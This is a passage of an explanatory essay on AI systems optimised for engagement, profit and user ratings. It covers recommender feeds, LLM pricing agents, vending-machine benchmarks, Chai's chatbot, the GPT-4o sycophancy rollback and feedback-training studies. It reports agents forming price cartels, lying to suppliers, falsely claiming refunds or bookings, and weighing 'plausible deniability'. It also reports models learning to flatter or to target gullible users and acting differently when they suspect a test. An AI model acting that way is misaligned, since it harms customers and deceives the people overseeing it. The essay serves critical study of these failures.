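Even a complete loop would leave part of Russell's claim unproven. Gauthier's team found that X's algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right, but a recommender can do that even if the change doesn't increase engagement. To show that a system had learned to shift preferences for the sake of engagement, researchers would have to find that the shift raised later engagement and that training had reinforced the behaviour for that reason. Russell co-authored both papers by Carroll's group, and in the 2022 one he and his colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences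 occurs in practice. His claim is a reasonable warning about what long-horizon systems could learn, but the evidence falls well short of supporting it as an account of what click maximisers have already done to politics.

### Users who steer the feed

Users can also influence the optimiser. Someone may skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want fifty more like it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how far ahead users must think for this to be worthwhile. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long.

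In one of the paper's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The songs hold the listener for longer, so an engagement-maximising algorithm favours them. If calm music is worth 10 points a step to the listener and the singer is worth 8, accepting the singer brings 8 points every time. Refusing once brings nothing at that step, but the algorithm learns what kind of listener this is and then plays calm music, which brings 10 points a step.

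If the listener gives each step a fraction *γ* of the weight of the one before, refusing is better when 10*γ* is greater than 8, or *γ* is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), which is roughly the number of steps that the listener takes into account. The general condition is:

effective horizon > *r*(calm) / (*r*(calm) − *r*(singer))

Here *r* is an item's value to the reflective self, and the critical horizon in the example is 10/(10 − 8), or five steps. A listener who looks more than five steps ahead steers the algorithm, while one who looks less far ahead keeps accepting the singer. If the singer were worth 9.5 instead of 8, the critical horizon would be 20 steps, but the listener would lose only half a point each time. The condition applies when people who do want the singer are common enough to determine what the algorithm plays by default.

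It helps to give users a signal that takes a little effort to send. Suppose the singer holds the listener twice as long as calm music does, and the app adds a "not interested" button that takes one point of effort to press. The critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5, because the listener can reveal their preference without refusing every song. But few people press such buttons in practice.

Shirali cites other researchers' empirical work in which users adjusted their behaviour to influence recommendations. Shirali's own model is purely theoretical. It assumes that users know exactly what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves.

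It also assumes that users' interests stay fixed during a session. Under that assumption, when the default works against the listener, an algorithm that plans further ahead can be easier for the listener to steer, because even occasional refusals are enough to change what it plays. But Bob's preferences can change, so planning further ahead gives the system an incentive to steer him.

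## What happens when the objective is profit?

Feeds mostly optimise for profit indirectly, through engagement. Pricing software optimises for it directly, as do AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by themselves) when a company puts them in charge of buying and selling. Profit has an advantage over clicks as a measure of value, because a sale needs a buyer who thinks the product is worth its price. But profit is only the seller's part of the value a sale creates, and a seller can increase that part without creating more value.

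### One market at several prices

A simple example is a song that costs nothing to copy. At a price of *P* dollars, people buy *Q* = 10 − *P* copies, so the keenest listener would pay almost $10 and the least keen almost nothing. If the song is free, listeners take ten copies and gain $50 between them (the area of a triangle, ½ × 10 × 10), which is the most surplus this market can produce. Competing sellers would push the price towards zero, since a copy costs them nothing.

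A monopoly that has to charge everyone the same price earns *P*(10 − *P*), which is highest at $5. It sells five copies and earns $25, and the five buyers gain $12.50 (½ × 5 × 5). Nobody gets the other $12.50, because people who value the song at less than $5 go without a copy that would have cost nothing to make.

Now suppose the seller knows the most that each person would pay and charges exactly that. It sells all ten copies and earns $50, while the buyers are no better off than if the song didn't exist. Economists call this efficient, because everyone who values the song gets it. Compared with the free song, it is also pure extraction, since the same ten people hear the same song and all $50 has moved from them to the seller.

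Most sellers know something about their customers, but not everything. Suppose software can sort buyers into equal bands by how much they would pay, and the seller charges each band its most profitable price.

| What the seller can do | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus | Lost surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the song away | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Charge one price | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Tell 2 bands apart | 31.3 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
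| Tell 4 bands apart | 39.1 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Tell 10 bands apart | 45.3 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Charge each buyer their maximum | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A little prediction helps the buyers. With two bands, the seller still charges $5 to the half willing to pay more and offers the rest a price of $2.50, which half of them accept. Student discounts work in much the same way. With three bands, the buyers' total gain falls back to $12.50, and with more bands they are worse off than under a single price. The waste keeps shrinking as prediction improves, so a regulator who looked only at efficiency would see an improvement at every step.

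Charging more than one price can also benefit buyers. If the song cost $30 to record, a single price would not cover the cost and nobody would record it. With two price bands, the seller earns $31.30, so the song gets recorded and buyers gain $15.60 instead of nothing. A seller who captures the whole surplus leaves buyers with none of it, but has a perfect incentive to improve the product, because every extra dollar of value to listeners becomes a dollar of profit.

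All of this assumes a single seller. If a rival offers the same song for $1, a seller gains very little from knowing that a listener would pay $9. Extraction requires weak competition as well as good prediction, so it matters a great deal whether pricing software can weaken competition by itself.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Firms that agree to keep prices high break the law in most rich countries. Algorithmic collusion is a looser idea, in which learning algorithms arrive at prices above the competitive level even though nobody designed them to.

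Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices for simulated competing firms. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate. After long training, they charged well above the competitive price. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gives the equations for this market, from which we can work out why the threat is effective. Each unit costs 1 to make. If both firms charge the competitive price, about 1.47, each earns about 22 a round. If a single owner set both prices, they would be about 1.92 and each firm would earn about 34. A firm that cut its price to 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.92 would earn about 41 in that round, a gain of 7. But if the cut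 sends both firms back to 1.47, the firm earns about 12 less in each round at that price, so a single such round more than cancels the gain. The threat can work on a program that understands none of this, as long as the program learns that price cuts tend to precede rounds with low profits.

Fish and colleagues mention two reasons to doubt that Q-learning would behave this way in real shops. Training takes a long time and costs money, and competitors can easily exploit the finished program.

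The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Profit margins rose after adoption at stations with nearby competitors, but not at stations without them. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

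Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, which makes this fairly convincing. If the software had simply matched prices to demand better, it should have raised margins there too. However, the researchers could not look inside the software. It may have learned to avoid price wars, or it may just have matched every cut so fast that cutting became pointless. Drivers pay more in either case, but the difference would matter to a regulator deciding what to forbid.

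### Language models as price setters

A language model can set prices without special training, which removes the main practical obstacle. Fish and colleagues put two copies of GPT-4 in the same simulated market for 300 rounds at a time. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperation or that its competitor was a computer.

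The researchers tried two endings to the instructions, in 21 runs each. In one, they repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both endings, but much higher with the first. In those runs the firms' joint profits came close to what a monopolist would have earned, and the agents sometimes charged even more than a monopolist would. A shop owner could easily write either ending without thinking of collusion.

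One reason may be that the agents wanted to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their notes mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let the agent choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that worrying about price wars can raise prices, but the agents mentioned them so rarely that this probably isn't the whole explanation.

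The result has held up in several variations. Fish and colleagues found it with noisy demand, with two kinds of pricing agent and, in the 2026 version of the paper, with the newer model GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports something similar in a market where firms choose how much to make of each of several products. The agents divided the products between them. These are small simulated markets with few sellers, while a real one may have dozens, and a newcomer can enter with lower prices at any time.

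The firms in the experiment never agreed to anything, which would make a case difficult for a prosecutor. They exchanged no messages, and their instructions look innocent. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a criminal enforcement official at the US Justice Department, who told a conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". His warning may make companies more careful, but it doesn't settle what offence they would have committed.

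### The RealPage case

The most prominent legal case about pricing software involves a more familiar kind of coordination. In August 2024, the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, an American company that sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, they alleged that the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords, that some of its features limited rent cuts, and that RealPage held meetings at which landlords shared sensitive information.

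RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025. The terms prohibit its software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) notes that RealPage pays no financial penalty. The company did accept a court-appointed monitor and agreed to help the government's case against property managers. RealPage's lawyer denied any wrongdoing and welcomed the government's "willingness to bless the legality" of its product changes, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

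A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The judge had approved a separate deal with Greystar, a large landlord, in March. In June another landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). The Justice Department and RealPage settled without a trial, so that case produced no ruling on whether the software raised rents illegally.

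The settlement removes the confidential data, which is the right remedy if pooled data was what kept rents high. It would not affect agents like those in the language-model experiment, which saw only their own results and their competitor's prices. Any landlord can look up competitors' advertised rents. If RealPage's customers all moved to independent pricing agents that learned to avoid price wars, rents might stay high even though every landlord complied with the settlement.

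### Agents told to run a business

An agent that only sets one price has few opportunities to misbehave. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives them more freedom by having them run a simulated vending machine business. In the original benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (2025), the main difficulty was keeping the agent on task. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine, announced that the business had closed, and then sent an emergency email about "unauthorized fees" when charges continued.

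Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. According to its instructions, its primary goal is to maximise profit, and it will be "judged solely on [its] bank account balance" at the end. Commentators have also quoted an instruction to do whatever it takes.

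In a version called the arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes an arena prompt under which all but the most profitable agents would be shut down.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 attracted attention for its misconduct. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how the model got its rivals to coordinate prices, which raised the price of bottled water to $3, and steered them towards expensive suppliers. It also told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Later models have varied a lot. The figures in the table come from Andon Labs' leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which averages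 several solo runs for each model.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
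| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices truthfully |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old supplier's price list. The agent's gain in such cases comes entirely from the supplier, since the soda is the same.

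The agents sometimes recognised what they were doing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also planned to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer to control the rival's supply. In other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

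### Does misconduct pay?

The results suggest that an agent told to maximise profit can win without cheating. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied. Fable 5 lied and colluded but finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the arena.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less misconduct and lower earnings than with earlier Claude models, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. In one case it agreed to a cartel, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and threatened a rival with a price war for charging less. Its earnings were low because it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, and often left its machine nearly empty.

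The top earners share more mundane strengths. Andon Labs says they work steadily throughout the year and get good prices from suppliers, either by bargaining hard or by finding cheaper ones. Even here, the same saving adds equally to the bank balance, and so to the score, although switching to a supplier with lower costs creates surplus and bargaining hard with the old supplier mostly transfers it.

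It is harder to say how much the misconduct reveals about real businesses. The agents often know that they are in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. People who bluff in poker can still be honest at work, and a good assistant might reasonably treat the benchmark as a similar kind of game. But a company hiring an agent to run its shop might still be uneasy, because the agent's good behaviour would depend on whether it correctly judged what was real. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it usually seemed to be trying to avoid a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often cited ethics.

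Awareness of the test also affects how well the agents do. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, November 2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, relays Andon Labs' findings on Claude Fable 5.2. The model recalled the benchmark's paper, including how the benchmark calculates demand. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customer complaints for exam questions. It also ordered too little to get wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth. An agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual because it thinks someone is grading it, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt, so the benchmark's results are becoming harder to interpret.

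Nearly all the evidence on conduct comes from Andon Labs, usually from five or six runs per model. *AutoVend* (2026) is a separate benchmark in which agents manage a network of vending machines, but its main result is about competence. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule for managing stock.

Agents have also done poorly with real money. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how close it came to succeeding and the odd ways it failed. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal's offices, an agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models start real businesses. The fifteen businesses it lists had made twelve sales in total, and all fifteen were losing money. For now,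 people seem at least as likely to take advantage of a shopkeeping agent as it is to take advantage of them. Scores in the simulation have risen quickly, though, with Grok's going from $35 with version 4.3 to $10,537 with version 4.7.

### Attention rents

An agent running a vending machine can only cheat the people it deals with, but a large platform decides what millions of buyers see, so it can make money by choosing the order in which products are listed.

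Economic rent is income above what a competitive market would pay, collected through an advantage in ownership, information or power. O'Reilly Media's *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* distinguishes rents that benefit society, for example by encouraging innovation, from rents that mostly benefit the powerful. In *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato apply the idea to platforms that direct users' attention. They argue that as such a platform grows, it becomes better able to extract rents from users, suppliers and advertisers.

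Suppose someone searches an online shop for a kettle. If no one paid for placement, the best match would appear first, and it would be worth $20 more to the buyer than its price. A rival manufacturer pays the shop $4 for the top position. The buyer trusts the order and takes the rival's kettle, which is worth only $15 more than its price. The shop gains $4 and the buyer loses $5, probably without noticing. If the maker of the best kettle instead pays the $4 to keep its place, the buyer sees the original list and the money only moves from the manufacturer to the shop. But if the manufacturer later raises its price to recover the $4, the buyer bears the cost.

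Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato argue in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* that shoppers rely on Amazon's ranking to make decisions, so they may keep clicking on inferior advertised products if Amazon places them prominently, and sellers have to pay to be visible. The paper defines a platform's dominance as its ability to ignore much of what it knows about quality and still make a profit. This is a useful test because merely having good information doesn't count in the platform's favour.

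The theory is hard to apply. Advertising can help buyers, for instance by introducing a good new kettle that has no reviews yet, and some of what sellers pay covers real services such as delivery and returns. Measuring the rent requires knowing what the best ranking would have been and what competitors would have charged for the position. Only the platform has most of that data, which is why O'Reilly and colleagues want regulators to make platforms disclose the measures they use to allocate attention.

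### When serving customers is the profitable course

Many economists and business owners would say that people with these worries underestimate how well markets protect customers. Customers who are cheated leave for a better shop and warn others, and the law deals with the worst offenders. A more capable profit maximiser should therefore treat its customers better, because it foresees more of these consequences. This argument is often right, but it depends on conditions that a company can check.

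Competition protects buyers if they can compare offers and switch easily, and if the sellers really compete. Better prediction can make offers harder to compare, because when every customer sees a different price, a buyer can't learn much about their own price from a friend's good deal. The pricing experiments also give some reason to doubt that sellers compete, because the number of sellers alone doesn't show whether their software has stopped undercutting rivals' prices.

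A seller's reputation protects customers if they find out that they got a bad deal and if losing them would reduce the seller's profit. Suppose that a vending machine owes a regular customer a $2 refund and makes 30 cents a week from her, or $15.60 a year. Refusing is profitable only if there is less than about a 13% chance that she will stop buying for the year. At an airport, where hardly anyone returns, refusing is nearly always profitable. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and price among the factors that determine sales in its simulation, and does not mention reputation. If reputation has no effect there, then agents that refused refunds were pursuing the objective correctly, and the same agents might give refunds in a shop with regular customers.

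Reputation doesn't protect the kettle buyer, because she never sees the list she would have got without the advertisement and so has no reason to complain. Medical advice, insurance and financial products have a similar problem, because customers may take years to discover that they chose badly. Reputation also does little for people outside the sale, like the residents of the street that fills with diverted traffic.

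Legal penalties discourage extraction if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. A firm that makes $10 million from coordinated prices and has a one-in-five chance of being caught would expect to lose money only if the penalty were more than $50 million. A settlement without a fine, like RealPage's, changes future conduct but lets the firm keep its earlier gains. Detection may also become harder. The arena agents discussed their cartels in plain English, which would be strong evidence in court, but the pricing agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues left only prices and private notes.

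Capable AI could strengthen the buyers' side too. A shopping agent could compare hundreds of kettles in seconds, ignore the advertisements and remember which shops refused refunds. That would restore several of the conditions, provided that the agent works for the customer. If the shop supplies the agent, or the agent earns a commission on what the customer buys, it gives the seller a more persuasive way to sell.

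## What happens when language models are trained on clicks, ratings or sales?

When a shop trains its AI assistant on sales, whatever the assistant wrote before a purchase becomes more likely next time. If flattery gets customers to buy a more expensive kettle, the assistant will learn to flatter them, even if the shop never told it to. A feed can only choose among posts that already exist, but a language model writes a new reply for each person, so it has many more ways to raise its score.

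### How a user's reaction becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, which requires a measure of how good a reply is. In the standard method, paid annotators rank several replies to the same prompt. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

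Users also judge replies as they use the product. Some press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, while others give indirect signs of what they think by sending another message, asking for a different reply or coming back the next day. These signals cost the company almost nothing, whereas annotators may have to rank tens of thousands of replies for a single system. Users also know things that annotators can't, such as whether the advice fixed their headphones. But a user who asks whether her business plan is brilliant may judge the answer less well than a stranger would, because she is hoping for a yes.

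Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out another difference between ratings from annotators and ratings from users. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user may have told the model a lot about their life before rating its reply. If a trick works only on lonely people, the model can learn to use it only on people who sound lonely.

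Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. It works on people in general, including annotators, and there is some evidence that training on annotators' rankings encourages it. So user feedback did not create the problem, though it may make it worse.

### Chai's longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Its researchers were unusually frank about training for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argue that such a chatbot should above all be optimised to be engaging and entertaining, which they measure partly by the length of conversations.

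The researchers labelled the chatbot's past replies automatically. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it, so in a conversation with ten replies, the first nine counted as engaging and the last did not. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels from the recent conversation. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each new message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest predicted score. This is similar to a ranked feed, except that a language model writes the candidates.

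With 24 million labelled replies, conversations became about 50% longer, and the best version lengthened them by up to 70%. Each tenfold increase in the data added about 11 percentage points to the increase in length, with no sign of levelling off.

But longer conversations were a poor guide to whether people came back. In a month-long A/B test, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with the same chatbot running without one:

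| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, possibly because people also answer replies that annoy them. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a related pattern with Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, where the people who had the longest conversations started fewer of them. The study didn't assign people to long or short conversations, so it is weaker evidence than Chai's test.

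Chai's simplest label also counts a reply as a failure whenever the user stops chatting after it, whatever the reason. A user might stop because her bus has arrived, or because the reply cheered her up enough to go out. A reply that made her feel guilty about leaving would count as a success if she kept chatting. This may matter little in an app that people use for entertainment, but it would matter more in one that people use for advice, where a good answer often ends the conversation.

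Asking Chai's users for ratings didn't help much. Reward models trained on the ratings lengthened conversations by at most 10%. About 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, so they gave little information about which replies were better. The researchers did not measure whether the longer conversations left users happier or lonelier. The paper is a rough draft, with an "X" in place of some results, but its main comparisons come from live tests on large groups of users.

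### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that it praised everything. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged more serious behaviour, in which the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

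OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. These include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

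An added signal can do this without anyone touching the old one. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. By the main signal alone, the frank reply wins by 0.2. But the flattering reply is 0.4 ahead on thumbs-ups, so it wins overall once they count for more than half as much as the main signal. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.)

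OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the standard tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that the model felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI launched the update because users liked it. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

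The A/B test was very unlikely to catch this problem. It measured how much users liked the replies, which the new signal had trained the model to improve, so a model that had learned to flatter would pass easily.

Users may not notice manipulation, or may not mind it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one manipulative. Participants readily spotted invasions of privacy and commercial agendas, but they often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as how chatbots normally talk. Some who recognised a manipulative reply preferred it anyway because it was comforting or convenient. The sample was small and the conversations were scripted, but a company can learn very little from a thumbs-up given by a user who doesn't notice manipulation or prefers it.

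OpenAI reversed the update within days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version as the default, a process that took about 24 hours. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that this version, from March, was among those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

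OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if OpenAI measures satisfaction by asking people weeks later whether the advice was good. Counting return visits would not have flagged the April update, which did well on that measure.

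OpenAI changed several things at once and outsiders can't examine the data, so the episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. But the company's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, and the company had no obvious reason to invent that explanation. The episode is probably the best public example of user feedback making a major chatbot worse. It also shows that a company can correct such a problem quickly when the flattery is so obvious that users mock it.

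### Advice for users who want bad advice

Williams and colleagues studied behaviour that most users would never see. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to users simulated by another language model. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to write more like its highest-rated replies and less like its lowest-rated ones. They never instructed it to manipulate anyone.

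| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Wants approval for something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a decision | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks |
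| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the method explored new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies. Selecting among small variations by their ratings was evidently enough to produce the harmful behaviour.

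In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is much less believable for therapy, where many people would appreciate an honest answer, than for booking, where no customer can see that the tool has failed. The researchers therefore made only a minority of the therapy users gullible, and gave the model background information about each user that hinted at whether they were. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sound advice.

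A model trained on thumbs-ups can get more approval by giving harmful responses only to the users who reward such responses. Suppose that 2 users in 100 give a thumbs-up only to harmful encouragement, and the other 98 only to sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-ups, while one that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it rewards gets all 100. The approval rate on the company's dashboard rises from 98% to 100%, which would look like a modest success. The targeting observed in training emerged even when the background information did not describe users as gullible.

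Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by having GPT-4o-mini, another language model, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the bad behaviour. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter mostly missed this, and a customer would probably miss it too. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

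Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change in the trained models. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before training, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble messages from gullible users. The added safety examples improved scores on these tests without removing the harm, so a developer who relied on the scores would have been falsely reassured. Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check, because when the researchers had it reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

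These results show what such training can produce, but not how often it happens. The researchers programmed the simulated users to judge badly, and they concede that the setting where users sought advice on decisions was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is still small. Larger models might have more robust safety training, or they might be better at recognising vulnerable users. Training over longer conversations was too unstable to show whether it makes manipulation worse.

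It's hard to say whether 2% is realistic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, the first figure is about 1.2 million people. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. None of these figures measures how many people would reward a chatbot for harmful advice.

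### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Ratings compare a reply with what one user hoped for, but in a market a seller's message also has to beat its competitors' messages. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write messages that win this kind of competition. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news articles. For each task, a model wrote two versions, twenty simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the version most of them preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict what the simulated people thought of the two versions.

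The instructions told the models to stay truthful. After training, the researchers had GPT-4o check the texts for problems. With the second training method, the shares of problematic texts changed as follows:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
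| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 7.5% boost in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures are for Qwen, and they mean that the trained model won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version and that the number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. With the same training, Llama's number fell from about 80 to about 57. Other headline figures in the abstract pair results that don't belong together, such as Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

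"Disinformation" is also a strong word for some of the errors. In one example, a news article said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote 80. The simulated readers apparently could not check the article, so they could not penalise the model for getting the number wrong. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know the facts and penalise such inventions.

The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales pitches rose for both models with both training methods and both audiences, but the increase in misrepresentation was never much more than one pitch in a hundred. El and Zou's conclusion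 that competitive training "consistently erodes alignment" is stronger than these figures support.

One check used real people, who compared sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. So learning to please simulated customers can carry over to real ones, at least when they judge only a description and don't try the product.

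This result is also some evidence that the models didn't win by lying. Misrepresentation in Llama's pitches rose by only about 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain a 6-point gain in preference. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as clearer or livelier writing, or vague praise that GPT-4o didn't flag. A seller could probably discard the false pitches and keep nearly all of the benefit, but it may have little incentive to do so because the false pitches also sell.

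### Companions that resist a goodbye

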